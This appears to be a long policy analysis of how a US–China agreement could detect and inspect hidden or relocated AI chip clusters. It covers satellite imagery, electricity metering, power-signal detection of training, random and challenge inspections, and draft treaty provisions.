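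A location check can confirm where a chip is, but not who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The Malaysian case is an example of the same problem. A continuing record would therefore need to include who is renting the chips, which is the information owners will be most reluctant to share.

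### Objections about privacy, cost and sovereignty

The privacy objection to the signal itself is fairly weak. The timing method doesn't reveal a chip's exact location or the data it is processing, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Buyers worry more about what else the chip's maker might build in. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. That protection applies only to this act, and a later Congress could pass a law requiring either feature.

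In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said in November that Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not answer requests for comment, so this rests on Foster's word. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects timed signals to become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows. Tech Policy Press considers real-time tracking infeasible at scale, but a weekly reply is much less demanding than continuous tracking.

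Sovereignty is the hardest of the three for an international agreement. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for location tracking. A year later, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also raises the question of whether such measures would preserve other countries' trust in American technology. If that trust erodes, buyers may turn to Chinese chips without American tracking, and the record would cover a shrinking share of the world's computing power.

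A treaty would need the same feature in both countries' chips, but whoever installs a private key at the factory could keep a copy and use it to fake replies. The United States would have to trust keys installed in Chinese factories, and China would have to trust the keys in Nvidia's chips. Joint inspectors could watch the installation if both governments let them into the plants. Until then, inspectors could use Scher and Thiergart's low-technology alternative, which is to count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to show that none leave.

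## What satellites and power grids can detect before and after a move

Counts, cameras and signed replies can track only chips that somebody has already recorded. If an unrecorded cluster moves, investigators have to find the new building from outside, by its cooling equipment, heat or electricity use. Their chances depend mostly on how many chips the operator keeps in one place.

### What a satellite can pick out

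The largest AI data centres are easy to see in high-resolution satellite images. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says analysts look for big halls with flat, pale roofs, rows of backup generators, a substation, and clusters of cooling towers with large round fans. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. The images don't show the chips, so analysts estimate computing capacity from the cooling equipment, public filings and the efficiency of the chips on sale. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, gives 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of computing equipment for a Google campus in Nebraska.

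Public mapping gets less reliable as sites shrink. FAS concentrates on data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings without clear visual features. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI warns it can miss obscure sites and that many data centres under 100 MW may go unreported. The example cluster of ten thousand H100s needs only about 15 MW.

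Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined satellite search can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which they equate with 10 MW, if the operator makes no effort to hide them. The limit is at this size because of the cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an image shows | Without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building | Mostly detectable |
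| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Hard to distinguish |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nothing distinctive |

A 10 MW facility can fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious.

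The evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to measure a detection rate, since a program that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. If such a program also wrongly flagged one in a hundred of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in Parshall's US data, analysts would have 59,000 buildings to rule out.

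More efficient chips will make a 10 MW limit less useful. Epoch AI expects the Omaha campus to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by late 2028, which would cut the power per H100-equivalent from about 1.2 kW to 0.44 kW. At that rate, a 10 MW building could hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents. A covert operator may have to use older chips, though, which would make its site easier to detect.

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the operator tries to hide them, although they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. They admit this range is very uncertain, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than open research. Baker and colleagues similarly expect satellites to have difficulty detecting underwater data centres and other well-hidden sites. Seismic and acoustic sensors might pick up the machinery of an underground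 site. Because someone has to place them nearby, they can confirm a suspicion but are of little use in a wide search.

Satellites are most likely to find a relocated cluster if the operator has to build something, because analysts can check old images to see when a substation or cooling plant appeared. If the operator moves into a finished building that is already on a watch list, infrared images could show when it comes into use. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data centre may stay in a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. If one building on the list went cold and another warmed up a few weeks later, investigators would have good reason to look at the second. They would still need other evidence that it held AI chips, since satellites are unlikely to tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one.

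### Training without a large site

Distributed training could remove the need for a building that satellites can recognise. In the method Rahman models, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. After every few steps, the sites exchange compressed summaries of their changes and average them. A site with 16 H100s needs less than 40 megabits per second for this, which is slower than the average American household connection. Links inside a modern data centre are about ten thousand times as fast.

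Rahman's simulator estimates the cheapest way to complete a training run within two years. The figures below assume a 100-megabit-per-second connection and at most 16 H100-equivalents per site, the largest cluster that could go unregistered under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Run size (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million |
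| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The number of sites rises so steeply partly because the copies of the model drift apart as more sites join, so averaging them wastes more of the work. At 34 sites, about 63 per cent of the computing is already lost. For the largest run, it is worth spreading each copy over two sites, which must then exchange far more data over a slow line. Estimates for the largest runs depend heavily on the network and the hardware. Parshall used a modified version of the simulator with a connection ten times as fast and got 298 sites for 10²⁶ FLOP, or 131 with unlimited memory as well.

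The operator also gets a worse model for its money. A small site has too little memory for a large model, so the operator has to train a small one on far more text than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ FLOP run on 4,706 sites would produce a model no better than one trained efficiently with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single cluster.

No one has published a distributed run of this kind anywhere near that size. The largest that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the compute of the smallest run in the table and one two-hundredth that of the largest. The simulator's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies, so its result for two sites is much more reliable than its result for 4,706. Rahman still considers it a robust finding that distributed training can exceed the proposed limits.

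MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an amendment to the institute's draft agreement that would make such training harder. Any site with more than 1,280 GB of chip memory would have to register, even if its computing power is below the limit. MIRI estimates that a frontier-scale run would then need five times as many sites and cost nearly twice as much. It also argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that some of the technicians visiting them would surely report it. That argument is persuasive for very large runs, but in Rahman's model a run at the draft's own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only two sites, which a few loyal employees could look after.

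*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. If Rahman's simulator is roughly right, satellites are already of little use against a determined operator who needs only 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

### What electricity meters show

Parshall calculates that even a small training site, with 16 H100s and their servers, draws about 16 kW, or 26 kW with cooling, as much as about twenty American homes. That load would be very conspicuous on a household supply, so the site needs a commercial or industrial connection, either with its own meter or behind a larger customer's meter.

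A training site with its own meter is easy to spot because it runs day and night, which keeps its average consumption close to its peak. Most businesses close in the evening, so their average is around half their peak. About 943,000 US commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average. Among 796 measured buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only six had an average above 90 per cent of their peak in a typical month. If that share held for all 943,000, about 7,000 buildings that aren't training sites would look like them, few enough for inspectors to visit. The measured buildings were mostly universities and public buildings, so the real number could be very different.

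Utilities already find hidden loads this way. Sacramento's utility helped police look for cannabis growers by giving them lists of customers whose power use averaged more than about 3.8 kW. A 16-chip site would draw about seven times as much.

The best precedent for searching a whole grid is in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that the number of sites peaked at about 4,000, each drawing 20 to 40 kW. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, measured the power flowing into each part of its network and subtracted what the customers' meters recorded. Any difference beyond normal losses in the wires was electricity nobody was paying for. BC Hydro used about 9,000 measuring points and eventually cut theft by more than 80 per cent.

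This comparison can't explain much of the early improvement. Theft had been falling since 2012 because of smart meters and simpler analysis, and BC Hydro began comparing whole local lines only in 2015. The method also detects only stolen electricity. If a covert training site pays its bills, its consumption appears in both totals and cancels out.

A site behind a larger customer's meter is harder to find. Parshall assumes such a site would go unnoticed if it used less than a fifth of its host's electricity. A 16-chip site would therefore need a host that uses at least 128 kW on average, and about 235,000 American sites are large enough. Meter records alone can't show which of these hosts has a hidden site, so inspectors have to check in person.

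Far fewer sites can host a large cluster. A cluster of 2,048 chips draws 3.3 MW, and fewer than a thousand American hosts could absorb that load. Only about fifty industrial plants, mostly refineries, steel mills, chemical works and chip factories, are big enough for 20,000 chips. A typical local power line carries about 6 MW, and the example cluster of ten thousand H100s needs more than twice that. The utility will know every customer of that size, so a large cluster should be much easier to find again than a small one if the utility cooperates.

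Moving a small site also gives the authorities another chance to detect it. Parshall tested a simple alarm that goes off when a customer's monthly electricity consumption rises by at least a fifth and stays that high for six months. It missed 17 to 26 per cent of sites whose hosts used one to five times as much electricity as the site itself. If the alarm misses one site in five, and one miss doesn't make another more likely, it would miss only one in 25 at two successive hosts of that size. But the six-month wait is long, and the alarm also went off for 17 of 804 meters with no hidden site behind them. At that rate, a million meters would produce about 21,000 false alarms.

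### Random inspections when the sites keep moving

Parshall calculates how many possible hosts inspectors would have to visit at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one secret site within two years. Two years is about the longest training run worth starting under a treaty that slows AI progress.

Suppose that N buildings could be hosts, k of them contain a secret site, and inspectors visit n different buildings. Each site has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping, so the chance that all k escape is about (1 − n/N)^k. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

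n ≈ N(1 − 0.05^(1/k))

With 235,000 possible hosts and 131 secret sites, inspectors would need to make about 5,310 visits in two years, or roughly 2,650 a year. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, does about 30,000 inspections a year. The inspectors would have an even chance of finding their first site within about five and a half months. The operator wouldn't gain by using twice as many sites to finish in one year, because the inspectors would then be twice as likely to find one on each visit.

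Now suppose that every site moves to a random host between one visit and the next. Inspectors can no longer cross a building off the list, since a site may move in after they leave. Each visit has a k/N chance of finding a site, so

(1 − k/N)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − k/N)

This gives about 5,370 visits, so constant relocation adds only about 60, or 1 per cent. After 5,310 visits, inspectors would have ruled out only about 2 per cent of the buildings, so they lose very little when those buildings become possible hosts again.

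A tip is useful only for the address it identifies, so moving the facility can make the tip worthless. Random inspections don't have this weakness because inspectors start with no information about where the sites are.

Relocation hinders inspectors more when there are few sites, because they then have to check much more of the list. The table compares three cases based on Parshall's figures.

| Secret sites | Possible hosts | Visits if sites stay put | Visits if sites keep moving |
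|---|---|---|---|
| 131 sites of 16 chips (10²⁶ FLOP) | 235,000 | 5,310 | 5,370 |
| 13 sites of 16 chips (10²⁵ FLOP) | 235,000 | 48,400 | 54,200 |
| 1 site of 2,048 chips (10²⁶ FLOP) | about 690 | 660 | 2,070 |

Finding a single 2,048-chip site takes more than three times as much work if the site moves, but even 2,070 visits in two years would be manageable. The operator would also struggle to find a new host with 3.3 MW of spare power each time it moved.

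Rahman's estimates give a wider range. Finding one of 4,706 sites would take about 150 visits, so an operator with a slow connection would be very vulnerable to random inspections. Finding one of the two sites needed for 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 182,000 visits in two years, which is three times OSHA's annual rate. Random inspections could therefore help enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but they are nearly useless for enforcing one of 10²⁴.

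Parshall's main figures are optimistic in other ways too. They assume that meter records reveal every site that uses more than a fifth of its host's power. The simple alarm misses some of those sites, and adding their hosts to the list multiplies the number of visits by 1.9. If inspectors also overlook half the sites they visit, the total for 131 sites rises to about 10,000 visits a year, which would still be a third of OSHA's workload.

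Advance warning would hamper inspectors far more than relocation alone. The calculation assumes that sites may move often, but not in response to the inspectors' plans. A 16-chip site fits in a van, so an operator with enough notice could move it before a visit. If d is the chance that a visit to the right building finds the site, the number of visits has to be divided by d. If every host got five days' notice and sites left at the earlier rate of 20 per cent a day, d would be about 0.37 and inspectors would need some 14,400 visits. They would need about 53,000 if the operator could clear nine out of ten sites in time, and no number would be enough if it could clear them all.

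A leaked inspection schedule is worse than a leaked tip because it lets the operator protect all 131 sites, while a leaked tip endangers only one find. Inspectors can limit the damage by drawing each address at random shortly before they set out, so there is no long list to leak.

The first successful visit exposes less than 1 per cent of the network's chips, but it also warns the operator, who can immediately start moving the other 130 sites. MIRI expects that evidence at one site may lead to the rest. Inspectors would have to follow up that evidence within hours or days, without making a new request for each site.

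### Recognising training from its power signal

An operator might also move only the forbidden training run, by sending a checkpoint to a declared data centre and continuing there. No chips would be missing, and the data centre's total electricity use might look normal, but a power meter that samples rapidly could still detect the training.

The test in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* looks for the regular rhythm that training produces in power use, about one cycle a second. Faults and overheating make this rhythm drift. A simple test for a fixed frequency found 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 per cent when the rhythm drifted moderately. The paper's test follows the frequency as it changes, using a method developed for sonar and later used in searches for gravitational waves. From five minutes of data, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs,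 with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without training.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried eight kinds of disguise, and the strongest hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the test still caught most runs disguised that way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Inspectors would probably soon learn of a forbidden run that moved to a data centre with such a meter.

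These results come from simulated power data, because the researchers had no recordings from a large data centre. The test also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so some ordinary computing could set it off. If the site is allowed to do small training runs, the test can't show whether a run it detects is permitted. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power use could hide the rhythm from a meter outside, and operators may install it anyway to protect the grid. Inspectors would then have to put their meter closer to the chips.

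The test also requires a meter that the inspectors own and can check for tampering. The meter must take at least two readings a second, far more than ordinary utility meters store.

Parshall looked for similar rhythms further up the grid by adding the recorded power use of AI jobs to real measurements from two research campuses in California. With one wiring arrangement, the detector found a hypothetical 16-chip site in nearly every hour, even at the supply to a whole campus, but with another it usually lost the signal among ordinary loads. False alarms would also be overwhelming nationally, because one a day on each of America's 200,000 local power lines would add up to six million a month.

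### When a rival government controls the meters

Parshall assumes that the authorities can trust the grid data, which is reasonable when a government searches its own territory for a private company's secret sites, but not when the government itself is hiding the sites. A state that owns the utility can alter the records, leave a customer out or put the chips on a military base whose electricity consumption it never publishes. A site that generates its own electricity wouldn't appear in the records.

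Foreign inspectors could try to check the records against the country's total electricity production, but a small network would use less than the margin of error. According to a British study that Parshall cites, the uncertainty in annual network losses is 0.15 to 0.3 per cent of the electricity distributed. For BC Hydro, which sold about 53,000 GWh in the year to March 2014, that would be 80 to 160 GWh. The 131 sites would use about 30 GWh a year, and even the ten-thousand-chip example, at about 131 GWh a year, would fall within that range. China's grid is much larger than British Columbia's, so its margin of error would also be much larger.

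Satellites can observe a site without the host state's permission, so they remain useful when that state is uncooperative. Surveillance aircraft can take more detailed pictures, but the host can refuse them entry to its airspace. Foreign inspectors could install their own meters at declared data centres, but only with the host's consent.

Random visits would be much less effective abroad. The host government issues the visas and provides the escorts, so it would often know in advance where inspectors were going. It is also unlikely to accept thousands of visits a year, given that New START allowed each side only 18. If another country had 235,000 possible hosts and 131 secret sites, 18 surprise visits a year would have only a 2 per cent chance of finding a secret site within two years. The chance would be about even against a network of 4,706 sites, but a government could surely provide the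 faster connections that would let it use fewer sites.

Each government could instead carry out the random inspections on its own territory while the other checked that it did them properly. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would do this. Foreign observers might choose some of the addresses and join those visits without notice. This would test the national inspectorate's honesty more than it would search the country. The observers would still depend mostly on tips to find sites that a government was protecting.

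## A draft US–China agreement and its 24-hour access rule

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is probably the most detailed published plan for dealing with hidden AI chips. Its fifteen articles are meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Much of the wording is identical, but the two versions give different governments the power to order an inspection. Both describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

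### What each country would have to declare

The rules apply to any "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Three eight-chip servers in one building are enough to qualify. Chips in separate buildings also count as one cluster if they work on a job together, or if the links between the machines total more than 25 gigabits per second. Scher and colleagues add a limit of 1,280 GB of chip memory, which the book's version lacks. This limit is MIRI's countermeasure against distributed training.

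Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country must find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register lists the chips' location, type and number, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. The country must update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move them into bigger halls and use them remotely.

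The 120-day deadline looks optimistic given the draft's own schedule. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to reach clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they expect finding the rest to take two years. Officials would also go to the major data centres on the first day to prevent chip smuggling.

A government could hide its chips during the negotiations, before the rules apply. To counter this, the draft's commentary recommends that intelligence agencies map large clusters in advance. Inspectors could later compare the register with chip and server makers' sales records, since even a secret state programme probably bought its chips through a traceable seller at some point.

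Several rules restrict movement after that. A country must give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, and inspectors may watch the move. Scher and colleagues also require the agreement's technical body to approve the move, whereas the book's version requires only that inspectors have had the chance to observe it. Both versions forbid splitting a cluster to get below the limit, and both forbid deliberate concealment from satellites and other national technical means.

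Both versions also ban rotating chips among sites, but only for stocks small enough to remain outside declared facilities, and only when the rotation is meant "to defeat monitoring". An owner who moves 16 chips to a different office every month could claim another motive, such as lower rent.

For a large hidden cluster, the notice rule is much more useful. Trucking out sixty servers breaks the agreement unless someone announced the move two weeks earlier, so the draft in effect contains a permanent movement freeze. However, a country may report emergency transfers afterwards, and an operator caught with loaded trucks would surely claim this exception. The final text should therefore suspend it at any site under a challenge inspection, unless lives are in danger.

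### From a tip to the gate

Article X sets out the inspection procedure:

1. A member country, or the agreement's own information office, presents credible information about dangerous AI activity.
2. The Executive Council, which governs the agreement, asks for more information, drops the matter or calls an inspection.
3. The host country has 24 hours from that call to let inspectors in.
4. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search any person or vehicle leaving it.
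5. The inspectors enter and pass on to the council only what bears on the agreement.

Neither country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The procedure borrows from the chemical weapons treaty but cuts the longest delay before entry from five days to one. It also allows inspectors to search private cars and people on foot, which the older treaty exempts from search. Neither the draft nor the older treaty covers data leaving over a network.

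How well the exit searches work depends on who carries them out. Scher and colleagues give the task to "officials from a Party", and since the host is itself a party, it could argue that its own police are enough. The book's version adds officials of the international agency but sets no deadline for the host to admit them to the gate. Inspectors already stationed at declared data centres in the same country might arrive soonest, if the agreement let them leave their posts for this purpose.

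Article X also doesn't define how far a suspected site extends, so an operator could move servers into the building next door and argue that the inspection doesn't cover it. Under the article, inspectors can't follow a truck to a new address without another council decision, although they would probably need to do so within hours.

### Who can stop an inspection

| Provision | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
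|---|---|---|
| Council members | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries |
| Approval of an inspection | Consensus | Majority |
| Deadline for the council's decision | None | None |
| Approval of the inspectors | The inspected country and the country that asked | The same |
| Access to the agency's information | The United States and China receive everything | No special right for either country |

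The consensus rule lets China and the United States each block any inspection on its own territory. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, the draft doesn't make an accused member abstain. The 24-hour rule therefore binds only countries outside the council. If Washington and Beijing both suspected a cluster in a third country, they could order an inspection there without giving that country a vote. Each new council member would also gain the power to block inspections on its own territory.

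Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement because it reflects who holds power over AI. No agreement would work without the United States and China, and each would run its own verification effort alongside the technical body. This is a realistic view of what the two governments might sign. But according to the draft's commentary, each would also suspect the other of hiding chips, and a veto would leave those suspicions unresolved.

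The book's version deals with this much better because eight of its 15 council members can order an inspection anywhere, and the accused country has at most one vote. The United States, Britain and France would need five of the ten elected members to get inspectors into a Chinese site if Russia sided with China. The same rule would let eight other governments send inspectors to an American military laboratory, which may be why the two powers would prefer a veto.

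The inspected country could also cause delay by objecting to the inspectors. Both versions provide for lists of inspectors approved in advance, which should prevent most such disputes. Neither version specifies whether a country may withdraw its approval after learning of a request, and an agreement would need to prohibit that.

Under the version by Scher and colleagues, the technical body "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". If the United States gave it a tip about a hidden site in China, it would have to pass the tip to China. This would make the confidential sharing that Carnegie and Carson recommend impossible in the cases that matter most to the two powers. The same article also requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, which would conflict with passing on their full reports. Even with the name removed, a report might expose its source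 if only six people could have written it.

### Whether 10,000 chips could leave in time

The 1,250 servers in the example cluster weigh roughly 160 tonnes. Suppose two workers need 20 minutes to unplug a server, slide it out of the rack and roll it to the loading bay. One pair would need about 417 hours to move all the servers, while 18 pairs working at once would need about 24 hours. Twenty trucks would each carry about 62 servers. If each truck takes an hour to load, a single loading bay could handle all of them within 24 hours.

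An operator with a plan and enough staff could therefore empty the hall before inspectors entered, provided that nobody searched the trucks. If trucks were searched, the first one would reveal the operation, since it would be carrying about 500 undeclared chips. Smaller vehicles wouldn't help much. If each van carried only a lawful stock of 16 chips, clearing the site would take 625 vans, or one every 2.3 minutes for 24 hours.

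The low limit of 16 chips also makes a partial removal much less useful to the operator. If the searches began six hours after the council's call, a quarter of the chips might already be gone, but the remaining 7,500 would be over 450 times the limit. The operator would have to remove 99.84 per cent of the chips to leave no violation, and three servers left behind would prove a breach. The operator would keep any chips it got out, but it could no longer claim that the tip was false.

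Such a move would also create about 92 witnesses, including the drivers and two shifts of loaders. Article X protects employees, contractors and suppliers who report violations, along with relatives and close associates who are at risk. It voids confidentiality agreements that would silence them, makes retaliation a breach and requires member countries to offer asylum. If each of the 92 had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the move, and they decided independently, there would be a 60 per cent chance of at least one report. If a government instead used soldiers who were each a tenth as likely to report it, that chance would fall to 9 per cent.

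### What happens before the 24 hours begin

The access deadline starts when the council makes its decision, but an accused government on the council learns of the request earlier. Foreign officials may also search vehicles leaving the site only after the decision. If the council debates for three days, the operator has three days to load trucks that no foreign official may search.

A country can also begin under Article XI by raising its concern with another country. The other country must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first country can ask the council for an inspection. This step is optional in both versions, and a government with a fresh tip about movable chips should skip it.

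The table applies the decay model's rate of 20 per cent a day from the moment the accused government learns of the suspicion. In the last column, searches begin six hours after the council's call and catch everything.

| Route | Days until entry | Chips still there, no searches | Chips still there, with searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council acts at once | 1 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| The council debates for three days | 4 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
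| Article XI first, then the council acts at once | 6 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Article XI first, then a three-day debate | 9 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

At this rate, a three-day debate harms verification far more than the 24-hour delay in access. Searches start too late to make up for it. It would be best to start them when a country files its request, before the council decides. An innocent site would then have outsiders at its gate for a few days, which is a real burden but a smaller one than an inspection of the whole building.

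A country outside the council might not hear of the request until the call. If so, the target would suspect nothing during the debate, and its relocation rate would stay low. The 24-hour rule would work best in such countries, as long as no council member warns the host.

The training may finish sooner than any of this. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit, takes about three days on 10,000 H100s at the efficiency assumed earlier. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent efficiency, and get 1.2 days. An accused government could start the run after receiving an Article XI letter, finish it, copy the model abroad and still answer on time. The draft's commentary concedes that even five days may be too long.

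On the draft's assumptions, a cluster of 1,000 H100s needs 11.7 days for the same run, so inspectors using the fast route could interrupt it. With 10,000 chips, the run would probably finish before inspectors arrived, and they could find only the cluster, which the draft bans anyway. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the accuser doesn't have to prove the operator's intent.

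### Other ways to find undeclared sites

Baker and colleagues give inspections of suspect sites only a supporting role. Inspectors rely on others to locate a site first, and others may never find a well-hidden data centre or a training run spread over many small sites. RAND instead proposes checking the chips' chain of custody. Inspectors would pick chips at random and verify where each one is and who owns it, from the factory to its destruction. An operator who moved a cluster would still have to account for its chips. Investigators could perhaps also trace many of the chips sold before the records began.

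A more ambitious option is a chip or server that slows itself down unless it regularly receives a new digital licence. Without new licences, a hidden cluster would soon become useless wherever the operator moved it, so inspectors wouldn't need to know where it was. This would be the strongest safeguard against relocation if it worked against a determined state, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips' security features are robust enough. Replacing four million H100s with safer chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

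In the short term, the RAND paper relies more on what staff could tell inspectors. By its count, OpenAI's GPT-4 had 287 named contributors and Google DeepMind's Gemini had 1,254, and these lists probably leave out construction and maintenance workers. Inspectors could interview staff regularly, so that an employee with something to report wouldn't have to seek them out. A state could respond by using a small, closely watched team, which would be easier to assemble if AI did more of the engineering.

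Wasil and colleagues recommend the same regular interviews, because a government may physically prevent its employees from contacting an inspectorate. They also propose challenge inspections at short notice, but don't set a deadline for letting inspectors in. Their most useful addition for a target that moves is customs and financial records, which could reveal a surge of chip imports into a region or a large purchase of specialised equipment even after an operator has emptied a hall. They acknowledge that an operator could respond by, for example, buying through shell companies, using older chips or placing the data centre inside a power plant. They therefore recommend combining methods so that one covers another's gaps.

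Harack and colleagues also want small data centres monitored, but these are harder to find. For checks between countries, Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers and supply-chain records as very useful even for clusters of 16 chips. They rate satellites as only somewhat useful at 1,000 chips and of no use at 100.

These proposals are better than the 24-hour rule at finding a site, and most lose less of their effectiveness when the site moves. None can replace the rule, because inspectors can't count the chips in a hall from a customs record or an informant's report. Chain-of-custody checks would also be the best source of tips for inspectors, because a batch of missing chips would justify a search without relying on a spy.

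### Objections and replies

Governments will worry first about spies among the inspectors. The draft requires mutually approved inspectors, who must report only relevant findings. Baker and colleagues point to decades of nuclear inspections in which the host's officials accompanied inspectors at all times. These safeguards limit what an honest team learns, but a rival could still use a weak suspicion of covert AI training as a pretext to enter a weapons laboratory. The consensus rule prevents this abuse by letting the target refuse an inspection, but a guilty target can refuse too. A majority vote after a confidential review of the evidence seems a better compromise.

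The sovereignty objection is harder to answer with procedure. Wasil and colleagues expect a country's willingness to accept inspections to depend on how much it distrusts its rivals and how dangerous it thinks AI is. Scher and colleagues offer countries an incentive to join, since only members could own or operate AI chips that might be dangerous if unsupervised. They also argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should persuade leaders to accept the intrusion. A government that puts the risk much lower would probably reject a rule requiring it to open any building in the country at a day's notice. It couldn't easily sign and then withdraw, because it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its covered clusters.

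Twenty inspections a year is slightly more than New START's 18, but far too few to search a large country at random, so they can work only with good tips. If one tip in four is correct and the chips are not moved, twenty inspections have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden site. A state could lower that chance by planting false leads or equipping harmless halls to look suspicious. If only one tip in twenty is correct, the chance falls to 64 per cent. If a three-day debate also gives the state time to move the chips, so that only 45 per cent of the correct tips are still correct when inspectors enter, it falls to 37 per cent.

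The council can raise the quota, but in the version by Scher and colleagues this again takes consensus, so the suspected country could block it. It would help if inspections that follow directly from the discovery of a site didn't count towards the quota of twenty. Otherwise, an operator with forty small sites could have one discovered and know that inspectors would run out of visits before they reached all the others.

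False alarms are less dangerous if countries can escalate their response to an unclear finding in steps. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification, then conducting a focused investigation, then applying more intrusive checks to the suspected part of the system. After that, a country could demand that the computing clusters concerned pause temporarily, or impose a partial penalty. This sequence is sensible for a declared data centre, where the machines will still be in place a week later. Machines at a hidden site could be moved, so the site needs a guard at the gate before anyone asks for clarification.

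### After a refusal

If the council finds a violation, Article XI lets it require extra monitoring, demand the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could also veto a finding against itself.

Article XII allows a single country to take "Protective Actions" without a council vote if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They are a last resort, so sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first except in emergencies. The acting country must keep its response proportionate, limit harm to civilians and publish a statement naming its target and the conditions for stopping. It may not use the attack to seize territory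 or overthrow a government.

The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these terms, and the council reviews it afterwards. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep this promise after a missile strike on its soil, particularly if it denied that the target held any chips. Under the consensus rule, an attacker on the council could also veto any finding that it had acted wrongly.

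The veto therefore protects a cheat from inspection and also leaves the other power relying on a location report that no inspector has checked when it chooses between sanctions and an attack. The book's version contains the same Article XII, but its majority vote gives the accuser a better chance of getting an inspector into the building before making that choice.

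## Acting without inspectors: the 1991 Scud hunt and proposals to sabotage AI projects

A state that cannot get inspectors into a suspected site can keep watching, make an accusation, or attack. Watching would improve its evidence, but the facility may move in the meantime, so a state willing to use force has a reason to attack early.

Suppose a state thinks there is an even chance that a building holds a forbidden AI project. Let stopping the project be worth 100 units. Any attack costs 5 units in retaliation and lost goodwill, and an attack on an innocent site costs another 10. Striking at once is then worth

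0.5 × (100 − 5) − 0.5 × (5 + 10) = 40

If the state waits until it is certain, it will never hit an innocent site, but a guilty one may have moved. With s as the chance that it hasn't, waiting is worth

0.5 × s × (100 − 5) = 47.5s

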